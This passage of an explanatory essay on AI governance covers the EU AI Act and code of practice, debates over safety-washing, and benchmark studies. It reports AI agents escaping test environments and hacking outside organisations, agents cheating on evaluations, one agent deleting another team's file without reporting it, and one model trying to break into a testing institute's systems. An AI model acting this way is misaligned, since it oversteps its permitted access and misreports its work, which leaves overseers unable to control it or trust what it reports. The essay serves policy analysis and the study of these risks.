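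The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), has two introductory passages that point to different origins. Recital 27 recalls the 2019 guidelines and lists their seven principles, which it describes as non-binding. Recital 110 explains systemic risk and draws on what it calls international approaches. The risks it mentions include CBRN weapons, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That last phrase has no counterpart in the seven principles, but it appears word for word in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had signed about five weeks before the compromise.

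Recitals help courts and officials interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves. However, binding articles in a separate chapter on general-purpose models support the content of recital 110.

### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reprints the Act's definition of systemic risk, which has three parts:

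- The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", for instance from one model to the many products that other companies build on it.

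This definition is wider than catastrophic risk, since a large violation of fundamental rights could meet it without anyone dying. It is narrower in another respect, because it covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. For example, at first only the most advanced models might give useful help with a dangerous virus, but a year later models anyone can download might do the same. A lawyer could then argue that the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models, even though the danger to the public has grown.

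Because officials cannot easily tell from a definition which models it covers, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The supercomputer that would need about three years to reach the threshold in President Biden's order would reach this one in under four months. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a language model by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just below the threshold. Increasing the parameters to 120 billion would exceed the threshold, at 1.08 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

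A model just above the Act's numerical threshold is hardly more dangerous than one just below it. A developer whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission, then either accept the extra duties or argue that the model does not present systemic risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers. *Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024) lets the Commission change the threshold as technology develops.

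The Commission may need to raise the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* was drafted on the assumption that only about five to 15 companies would have these duties, but an accompanying statement warns that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. If the threshold stays where it is, the Commission's staff will spend much of their time on models well behind the frontier.

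Once a model is in this class, the Act requires its developer to test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The articles leave it to technical standards to define which systemic risks to look for and how much risk is too much. Until those standards exist, a code of practice serves this purpose.

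### Who wrote the code

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed independent experts to draft the code. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Bengio also led the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley. Another of the nine drafters, Markus Anderljung, had asked NIST in 2022 to restore its deleted passage on catastrophic risk and alignment, without success.

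The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The drafters also held separate workshops for the companies that build the models. They published the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

Its stated objective includes promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, so the vocabulary of 2019 is still there. The list of compulsory risks is another matter. Every company that signs the safety chapter must assess four of them:

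- CBRN: making it much easier for people to cause attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, or making the effects much worse.
- Loss of control: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- Cyber offence: enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

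The entry on loss of control also names possible causes, including misalignment, deception, self-improvement, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and power-seeking. These cover the shutdown argument of Russell and colleagues, the concern about AI systems gathering resources, and most of footnote 20 from the expert group's 2018 draft. None of the earlier government texts had both covered so many of the researchers' concerns and carried legal consequences.

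### What a signatory does about loss of control

For a new model, a signatory promises to take roughly these steps:

1. Write scenarios for how people could lose control of the model. The company may not skip this because it considers the risk remote.
2. Test the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art, and guard against a model that deceives its testers or deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging.
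3. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. A label such as "moderate" is enough.
4. Define measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached, and forecast when a future model will reach the next.
5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail or that something "subverted".
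6. Continue to develop, sell or use the model only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise the company must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict or withdraw it.
7. Send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision and states the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

The company must also report serious incidents. If its model has led to a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must report it within five days of learning that the model was involved. The code counts a model copying its own weights out of secure storage as such a breach.

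The second step goes beyond testing a stop button, because the drafters told companies to check whether a model behaves well only during testing. They also invoked the precautionary principle for risks on which the science is incomplete, whereas NIST had set aside speculative risks from future systems in its generative AI profile.

The fourth step is weaker. A company must define its levels by what a model can do, and may also include what the model tends to do. This is cautious as long as models lack the skills to escape control, because a model that cannot evade its overseers is safe whatever its inclinations. Once a model has those skills, the risk depends mainly on whether it would use them, which a scale of capabilities does not measure.

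Companies also still choose their own levels, as they do under NIST's stop clause and the Seoul commitments. The third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, was a little stricter. It asked each company to name at least one level at which the risk would be unacceptable, particularly without adequate safeguards. For loss of control, it gave the example of a model that sabotages the development of later models by poisoning their training data. The final version asks companies to explain how they will use their levels to judge whether risk is acceptable, but no longer explicitly requires them to name an unacceptable level.

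Unlike NIST's framework, the EU rules require a company to show its risk levels and reasoning to an outside body, the AI Office. The company must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the Office can ask for more. But the company does not need the Office's approval to release a model. If it is acting in good faith, it may send the full report up to 15 working days after the model goes on sale, provided it first sends a shorter one.

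### How the list of risks changed

The first draft, published in November 2024, listed six types of systemic risk, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Two of them were later dropped as separate types.

| First draft, November 2024 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offences | Compulsory |
| CBRN risks | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory |
| Large-scale persuasion and manipulation | Compulsory, as "harmful manipulation" |
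| Automated AI research and development | A possible cause of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | An example for companies to consider when they look for other risks |

The change to automated research mostly affected where it was listed. The change to discrimination was more substantial, since a company must consider it but can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. The 2019 guidelines had made fairness one of seven requirements and put self-improving AGI in a footnote. Here the drafters kept the catastrophic risks on the main list and moved discrimination to an appendix of examples.

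In March 2025 several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, wrote to the Commission to complain that the third draft of the code made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. Large companies seem to have been more concerned with other parts of the code. Google's Kent Walker, for example, had objected in February to its rules on copyright and outside testing. The drafters' opening statement to the third draft does not attribute any change to a particular participant, so it does not show whether a company asked them to demote discrimination.

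They did have a reasonable legal ground for doing so, because systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and an old, simple hiring program can discriminate as badly as a new one. The Act covers such programs under its high-risk rules. The members of parliament could reply that the legal definition of systemic risk explicitly mentions fundamental rights, and that a biased model built into thousands of products does harm on a larger scale than any single hiring program can.

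### Who signed

The code is a voluntary way to meet the Act's mandatory duties. A company that signs can show compliance by following the code, while one that refuses must show it another way. Euronews (2025) reported about 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Anthropic also signed. The safety chapter has no practical effect on many of the smaller signatories because they do not build models in the systemic-risk class.

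Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice, complaining that it restricts innovation. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the first list of signatories. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and described the rest as "overreach". At least one developer therefore found the rules on weapons and loss of control easier to accept than those on copyright and transparency. This is a small piece of evidence against the assumption that companies always prefer the everyday parts of AI policy to talk of catastrophe.

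### Powers without a large staff

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only talk to companies informally. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel them, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require changes and restrict a model's sale, and the Commission can fine companies up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. Companies generally have another year to make older models comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

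The European Commission named CBRN incidents, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights in one sentence of its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It also referred to "AI acting outside human control" as a risk that had recently drawn public attention.

In July 2026, just before these powers began, the EU delayed much of the rest of the Act. An amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as machinery to August 2028. For at least 16 months, the Commission will be able to fine a developer for neglecting the risk of losing control of its AI, but the high-risk requirements it derived from the 2019 guidelines will not yet apply to hiring tools.

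The AI Office has too few staff for the job. Ana Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe reported, before the new powers took effect, that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The code's drafters had called for 100 in the safety unit alone. They admired the British institute, which uses higher pay and faster recruitment to hire experts from the leading AI companies, although it "does not even have regulation to enforce". They also complained that at the AI Office "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". Six years earlier, the expert group's "regular assessments" of long-term risks had already needed someone to do that job.

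### The escaped agents

The first test of the new powers was a kind of accident that the code's drafters had anticipated. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the internet during tests and broken into three outside organisations. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

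Citing a Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

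Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or in January. Two days later they had not begun. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

The Commission may have a weak case, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have argued that this exemption covers both incidents. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

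The text of the Act gives some support to each side, and a court may have to decide. The exemption in Article 2 does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and agents that attack real companies are at least acting outside the laboratory. Article 55 also requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale or use. However, the companies never intended to test in the real world, and Article 55 may apply only to models that are already on the market or about to be.

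CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* classifies the Act as product safety law, where the exemption is normal. A toaster that catches fire in the manufacturer's laboratory hurts no customers, but an AI model that can hack other organisations may do its worst damage before anyone has bought it.

### How much the earlier framework helped

The expert group's guidelines contributed very little of the content on systemic risk. None of their seven requirements mentions CBRN weapons, self-replication or a model that resists changes to its goals. The wording in recital 110 came from the Bletchley summit, and the drafters of the code included researchers who had worked on catastrophic risk for years. Legislators took up general-purpose models seriously once the models had become impressive, and began to listen at the same time to people who had been asking for rules on them since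 2021.

The earlier work did provide a bill. The Commission took three years to go from the first expert group to a proposal, and governments and the parliament had been negotiating for a year and a half when ChatGPT appeared. They agreed on rules for the most capable models about a year later. A new law would very probably have taken longer. The United States had no such bill, and the similar duties in President Biden's executive order ended when his successor took office.

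The chapter on systemic risk was added from outside, but it depended on a law started for other reasons. The word "trustworthy" mattered less than the fact that the law was unfinished. If the EU had passed the original proposal in the summer of 2022, the AI Act would not have mentioned loss of control, and supporters of the new rules would have had to persuade the EU to reopen a law it had just completed. The older design also had a drawback, since the exemption for testing makes most sense in a law about products and their uses.

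The people involved partly overlapped with those behind the 2019 guidelines. The Commission's scientific panel on AI has 60 members, including Bengio, Anderljung and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The members nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. Raja Chatila and Fredrik Heintz, who also sit on the panel, had belonged to the expert group that wrote the 2019 guidelines, and Charlotte Stix had coordinated that group after Smuha. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 on loss-of-control incidents and recursive self-improvement, which the expert group's draft had placed in "the very distant future".

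## The charge that reliability language invites safety-washing

"Safety-washing" is a variation on "greenwashing", which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. For example, a hotel card may ask guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet. Reusing towels saves water, but it also lowers the hotel's laundry bill, and guests may overestimate how much the hotel does for the environment. Someone who worked in AI ethics recalled hearing "safety-washing" in that field in 2018. By 2022, people worried about extinction were applying the term to AI companies. One was a start-up that planned to train a model to operate every software interface in the world and called this the safest path to general intelligence.

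A list from 2023, written for readers with the same worry, describes several ways for a company to overstate its work on safety:

- choose whichever approach to safety is most convenient
- say "safety" when it means other things the public wants, such as unbiased and inoffensive AI
- set up a safety team and publicise it, but give it little power
- promote the idea that concerns about AI safety are crazy

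Of these tactics, using "safety" to mean unbiased or inoffensive AI most resembles the history of trustworthy AI, because both depend on a word with several meanings. Calling the concerns crazy hardly belongs on the list, because a company gains no credit for reducing a danger it says does not exist. Metzinger's complaint about ethics-washing in the EU was that talk about ethics delayed law, whereas the complaint here is that one kind of safety work replaces another.

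### From a broad word to less pressure

The critics' case against reliability language has four steps:

1. Words like "safe" and "reliable" cover cheap and costly work alike, from reducing false answers to keeping control of a system that avoids shutdown.
2. Institutions tend to choose the cheap work.
3. Outsiders give them credit for reducing the danger of AI in general, including catastrophic risk.
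4. Because they already have the credit, they face less pressure to do the costly work.

This can happen without bad faith. Suppose public approval is worth £10 million to a company, reducing false answers costs £2 million and research on control costs £8 million. If outsiders cannot tell the two projects apart, either one earns approval, so the company gains £8 million from reducing false answers and only £2 million from research on control. If outsiders approve only of research on control, the company still gains £2 million from that research but loses £2 million by reducing false answers. An honest company that follows its incentives will therefore choose different work depending on whether outsiders can tell the projects apart.

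The claim about breadth is the easiest to support. The OECD's principle on robustness covers both a robotic lawnmower and the strongest AI model. But breadth matters only if work on the easier problems does little for the harder one, and some people disagree that it does so little. They argue that anyone who wants AI to be harmless in the future should learn to make it harmless now, so work on bias may also help with catastrophic risk. Amodei and colleagues made a similar argument about the office robot and the vase.

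The critics judge safety-washing by motive. A developer might work on sexist outputs to learn how to control a model, because sexism matters in itself, or because the problem people are worried about is too hard. Only the third motive makes the work safety-washing. Some researchers find the arguments for extinction risk weak and work on faulty medical or weapons systems instead. They are making AI safer and can fairly say so. All these people might run the same experiment, so an outsider can't identify safety-washing from the project alone.

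Institutions choose the cheaper work only if cost matters more to them than their own view of the danger. The first grants from the US programme Safe Learning-Enabled Systems fit this pattern, though many applicants may simply have been interested in robots. The British institute's fund for alignment research is a counterexample. The pattern seems to weaken when officials understand the costly problem and have money set aside for it.

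The claim about credit holds only if the audience is easily satisfied. Specialists would probably see through a claim like the start-up's, but ministers and voters might not. A survey of what ministers and voters think a "trustworthy AI" label covers would be good evidence, but the critics do not offer one.

Some people also object that there is no agreed standard for calling a safety effort fake. A regulator can compare a company's green advertising with its emissions, but nobody has an equivalent figure for the danger from an AI model. Without one, "safety-washing" can become an insult for anyone who prefers a different approach. This is a good objection to using the word loosely. The lack of a measure also means that honest developers cannot prove their work is real.

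Dan Hendrycks, who had helped write the Berkeley comments to NIST, tried to fill the gap with a questionnaire in which researchers explain how a paper reduces existential risk. One sceptic compared it to the ethics forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline, and feared it would push people to talk about safety when they had nothing to say about it. A defender replied that a written claim at least gives critics something specific to dispute.

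The last step, from credit to less pressure, has the least evidence. Credit might satisfy people, or it might lead them to expect more. A researcher who studied the Fair Trade movement reported that standards weakened and lax certification schemes multiplied after large companies joined, but called this only weak evidence about AI.

### Whether safety tests measure safety

Safety work takes no extra effort if a company was going to do it anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined this possibility in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. If larger and more capable models score higher on a safety benchmark simply because they are more capable, a company can present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

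Ren and colleagues first measured general capability as a single number, using the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests, including school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more because of its units. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results that varies most across the models. A model's capabilities score is the sum of its 12 rescaled results, each multiplied by its weight. This score accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation among the chat models.

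Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. This is 100 per cent if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other. If no models tie, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

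The following example uses real capabilities scores for five of the models and invented results for two safety benchmarks.

| Model | Capabilities score (real) | Benchmark A (invented) | Benchmark B (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 4.85 | 71 | 55 |
| Llama-3 70B Instruct | 4.58 | 78 | 70 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 1.10 | 60 | 41 |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | −1.86 | 52 | 48 |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat | −7.56 | 40 | 62 |

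On benchmark A, only the top two models change places. Each moves by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90 per cent. On benchmark B, the squared differences are 4, 1, 4, 0 and 9, which add up to 18, so the correlation is 1 − 108/120, or 10 per cent. A company could expect to do better on A just by training a more capable model, but would probably have to do something else to improve on B.

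For comparison, ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 per cent as low. They reversed scores where necessary so that a higher score always meant greater safety.

| Subject | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
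| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks largely tracked capability, including some linked to the accident framing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists scalable oversight as one of its five problems, but a benchmark that researchers used for it was almost a test of general ability. For image models, accuracy on ordinary photographs had a 97.9 per cent correlation with accuracy on a set of unusually difficult ones.

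Most of the bias benchmarks did not track capability. This counts against the common version of the charge, in which a company says "safety" and works on bias because that is easy. By this measure, a company can get safety credit without separate safety work by making a model more knowledgeable and accurate, while improving fairness takes deliberate effort. The correlations do not show whether that effort reduces catastrophic risk.

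Ren and colleagues also give a real example involving bias. The benchmark BBQ has one set of questions where the text leaves the answer open, so a biased model will fall back on stereotypes, and another where the text gives the answer. Its designers included the second set for comparison, and results on it had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported those results as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

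The negative correlations matter most for catastrophic risk. More capable models were more likely to give users the answers they wanted to hear, and contained more information that could help someone make a weapon. A company that published only its results on ethics and misconceptions could show steady improvement while these dangers grew.

Even the choice of formula can make calibration appear to improve when it has not. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If one model's stated confidence is always 60 per cent and it is right 60 per cent of the time, and another's is always 90 per cent and it is right 90 per cent of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds a term for uncertainty to the calibration error. Here, that term is the share of right answers multiplied by the share of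 wrong ones, which gives 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. The second model therefore appears much better calibrated, although it is only more accurate. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure of calibration error alone.

Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons for safety-washing. People assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their work as safety to win grants.

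A property can matter for safety even if it correlates highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer for patients, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues could accept this, because their advice is about where to direct effort and when to claim credit. If a property will improve anyway as models get better, researchers can do more good by working on something else. They also acknowledge that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. For example, a test of whether a model avoids the letter Q would presumably have a low correlation with capability, but it would not measure safety.

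The correlations are reported more precisely than 26 models can support, and several of those models came from the same developers. With a sample that small, chance alone would typically produce correlations of up to about 20 per cent in either direction, so a result of 33 per cent is not clearly below a limit of 40. However, the results were not particularly convenient for Hendrycks, who led the project and had helped create both ETHICS and the set of difficult photographs.

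### How often agents cheat

All the models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Testers have since turned to AI agents, which can do harm by acting as well as by giving bad answers. Some of their tests measure reward hacking, another of the five problems from 2016.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for this in tests of hacking skill, where a model must find a hidden string of characters without going outside set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using a forbidden or out-of-scope action as a shortcut. Every model tested tried it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates based on 475 runs per model, including 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. An AI monitor counted the cases and may have missed some.

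AISI found no clear trend between cheating and capability, and concluded that the details of training have a large influence. It asked roughly the same question as Ren and colleagues about much stronger models, but tested too few of them for a reliable correlation. If AISI is right, developers cannot count on cheating to disappear as models improve, and a lower rate is some evidence that a developer has done real work to reduce it. Cheating has to be measured directly because the models, when asked, described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

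In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security, published a wider comparison in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. The office robot made much the same mistake with the vase.

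InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, lists rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan files the benchmark under "loss of control", so here a problem from the accident framing led to a measurement relevant to catastrophic risk. This counts against any version of the charge that dismisses all reliability work as a distraction.

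How much low-stakes cheating bears on catastrophic risk depends on whether small cheats predict large ones. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes in its headline the view that they do. InternetUA also mentions August 2026 research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Still, a model might behave well on a task like clearing storage and differently when it has more to gain.

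A low average can hide a weak spot, too. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8 per cent. A good result on cheating doesn't guarantee a good result on other risks, which is why Gray Swan separately reports how easily people can get help with chemical and biological weapons. A developer that advertised its cheating rate as proof of general safety would be engaging in the safety-washing that critics describe.

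### Accidents, misuse and incentives

David Krueger, an AI researcher who later became a research director at the British institute, objects to sorting catastrophic risks into accidents and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that "accident" suggests something nobody could have predicted and so excuses the people responsible, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world. Krueger thinks it more likely that somewhat selfish people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He calls this structural risk and compares it to climate change.

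Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe introduced the structural perspective in 2019, in GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Besides accidents and misuse, they wanted analysts to consider how AI shapes competition between companies or states, and how that competition shapes AI. For example, AI might destabilise nuclear deterrence even if every system worked as designed and nobody misused one.

How people classify the cause of a possible disaster affects the remedy they choose. If the expected cause is an accident, the natural response is more testing and more careful engineers, which a company can provide itself. If the cause is a race in which careful companies lose customers, better engineering will not be enough, and governments may have to change the incentives or stop some development. Accident language can therefore make an internal testing programme look like a complete answer, even though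 testing a model would not reveal its developer's fear of losing customers.

Several readers disagreed with Krueger about the word:

- John Wentworth associated industrial accidents with obvious risks that somebody failed to reduce.
- Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" was more likely to excuse everyone, since it places the fault in the system.
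- Rob Bensinger's concern was that "accident" sounds minor, since people also use it for breaking a plate.
- Steven Byrnes found the distinction useful because newcomers tend to assume that any AI catastrophe would need somebody who wanted it.

These replies are fairly convincing about the word "accident", which is clearly compatible with blame, but less so about incentives. Krueger clarified that the main problem was presenting accidents and misuse as the only two options, and accepted that the distinction had probably been a useful simplification in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. But Krueger also thought that listeners who hear nothing about incentives tend to imagine either a science-fiction machine that wakes up or "boring old robustness problems". Many of the officials who wrote trustworthy AI frameworks seem to have imagined the second.

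### The search for another name

Krueger's later essay, *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, gives a history of the field's names. People worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015, partly to gain legitimacy by also covering problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This partly worked, but the term then lost its original meaning. Krueger writes that people popularised "existential safety" to fight "exactly this dilution". They also turned to "alignment", which was supposed to mean keeping a superintelligent system from pursuing the wrong goals.

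Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had signed the 2015 open letter, thought "AI safety" had come to mean topics that were easy to publish and fund, and promoted a blunter name, "AI notkilleveryoneism". By March 2023 the name had appeared in a post on the website of MIRI (2023), with "alignment" in brackets as an explanation. It is almost impossible to dilute, because nobody could use it for a less biased hiring tool. But it did not catch on widely, and it would be hard to put in the title of a government programme. It also commits people to a claim about everyone dying, which many who worry about catastrophe do not make.

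The meanings of the milder names kept changing. A researcher recently told Krueger that they only worked on alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thought the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. "AI safety" has again become shorthand for existential safety in some circles, while the Trump administration has treated it as a cover for left-wing politics. Krueger thinks early work on racial and gender bias in language models made it easier for the administration to do this, and connects the administration's view to the rebranding of safety as "AI security". If so, breadth did harm beyond what the critics argue, because opponents of one part of the field could discredit the rest.

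### The charge in reverse

Other critics think that talk of extinction is the safety-washing. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argued this in *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which was published three weeks after the Bletchley summit and quotes Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology. On this view, world leaders legitimised speculation about superintelligence and drew attention away from well-documented harms and rights violations. AI companies could look responsible about the distant future while keeping their present models secret and lobbying against regulation.

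This argument has the same structure as the original charge, except that the easy step is now signing a statement about catastrophe and the hard one is accepting firm limits on current products. Signing the Bletchley Declaration was certainly easy for governments.

It is less clear that it reduced pressure over everyday harms. President Biden's order covered discrimination as well as weapons, and EU legislators agreed on rules for high-risk uses of AI a month after the summit. Since then, the British institute has dropped bias from its work. The EU has postponed its rules on hiring tools while beginning to enforce its rules on loss of control. AlgoSoc feared this pattern, but governments had other reasons for both decisions, including political hostility to work on bias and complaints about burdens on business.

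AlgoSoc also points to reports that billionaires, mostly linked to the effective altruism movement, had paid for policy fellows in the British and American governments. This helps explain how extinction got onto the agenda, but it isn't evidence for or against the risk being real.

The engineering argument is stronger. Companies try to make a model's outputs more acceptable and reliable, but according to AlgoSoc, the history of safety engineering shows that "more reliable software is not necessarily safer". Harm depends on how software interacts with people, other machines and its surroundings. A general-purpose model also has so many possible uses that nobody can say exactly what it should and shouldn't do, so nobody can properly sign off on it. Dobbe therefore calls a safe frontier model an oxymoron. The robot vacuum cleaner example in Russell and colleagues' agenda also supports the distinction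 between reliability and safety.

AlgoSoc also expects certification to fail, and compares AI testing to the Peanut Corporation of America. When the company's peanuts tested positive for salmonella, its chief executive had staff repeat the tests until they got a negative result, and nine people died. The warning is fair for any system in which companies control the tests, including tests for catastrophic risks. AlgoSoc prefers the methods of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers analyse the whole system and not just the software.

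They go too far in claiming that the dangers of complex models have nothing to do with capability. In one AISI test, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. A weaker model could not have tried this. The institute's secure infrastructure stopped the attempt, and system safety engineers recommend this kind of protection around a model.

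## The case for a foothold in government, and for leaving catastrophe out

People who defend the broad frameworks disagree about the danger. Some believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and defend mild wording as a way to keep the subject within a government's remit until officials are ready to do more. Others think that speculative risks never belonged in the frameworks and were rightly removed. The first group hopes that governments will add catastrophic risks later, which the second group would regret.

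### Agreement without shared reasons

Charlotte Stix co-wrote a detailed version of the strategic argument while coordinating the EU's expert group. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) wanted people concerned with present harms and people concerned with advanced AI to make "incompletely theorized agreements". The term comes from constitutional law and means a decision that people support for different reasons, without settling which are right. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example. Stix and Maas thought such agreements suitable when the parties are unlikely to resolve their underlying disagreement soon but share an urgent practical problem.

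They drew on earlier attempts to bring the two groups together. Seth Baum had argued in 2018 for reconciling them. He also pointed out that measures against catastrophes often have near-term benefits, so people can support them without agreeing on the deeper reasons. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called in 2019 for bridging near-term and long-term concerns. A year later, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that a simple division was misleading because people's views differ on four separate scales: the AI's capabilities, its impacts, how certain those impacts are, and how extreme they are. For example, someone who fears extreme harm from today's models fits neither group.

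Stix and Maas feared that ministers would treat a divided field as a collection of interest groups. In 2003 a public quarrel between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the debate on nanotechnology to a caricature, and the field missed a chance to involve politicians in its responsible development. Opponents of anti-ballistic missile systems, by contrast, agreed on concrete policy goals in the 1950s and 1960s and helped to bring about the treaty of 1972. A few chosen cases are weak evidence, and the missile campaigners all wanted to stop the same weapon, an advantage that supporters of trustworthy AI lacked.

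Stix and Maas suggested cooperation on the publication of AI research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and technology that lets companies or governments steer what people see and do. A privacy rule that limits such steering could win support both from people concerned about surveillance today and from people concerned with the far future, who may fear that one generation will use the technology to fix its own values in place indefinitely.

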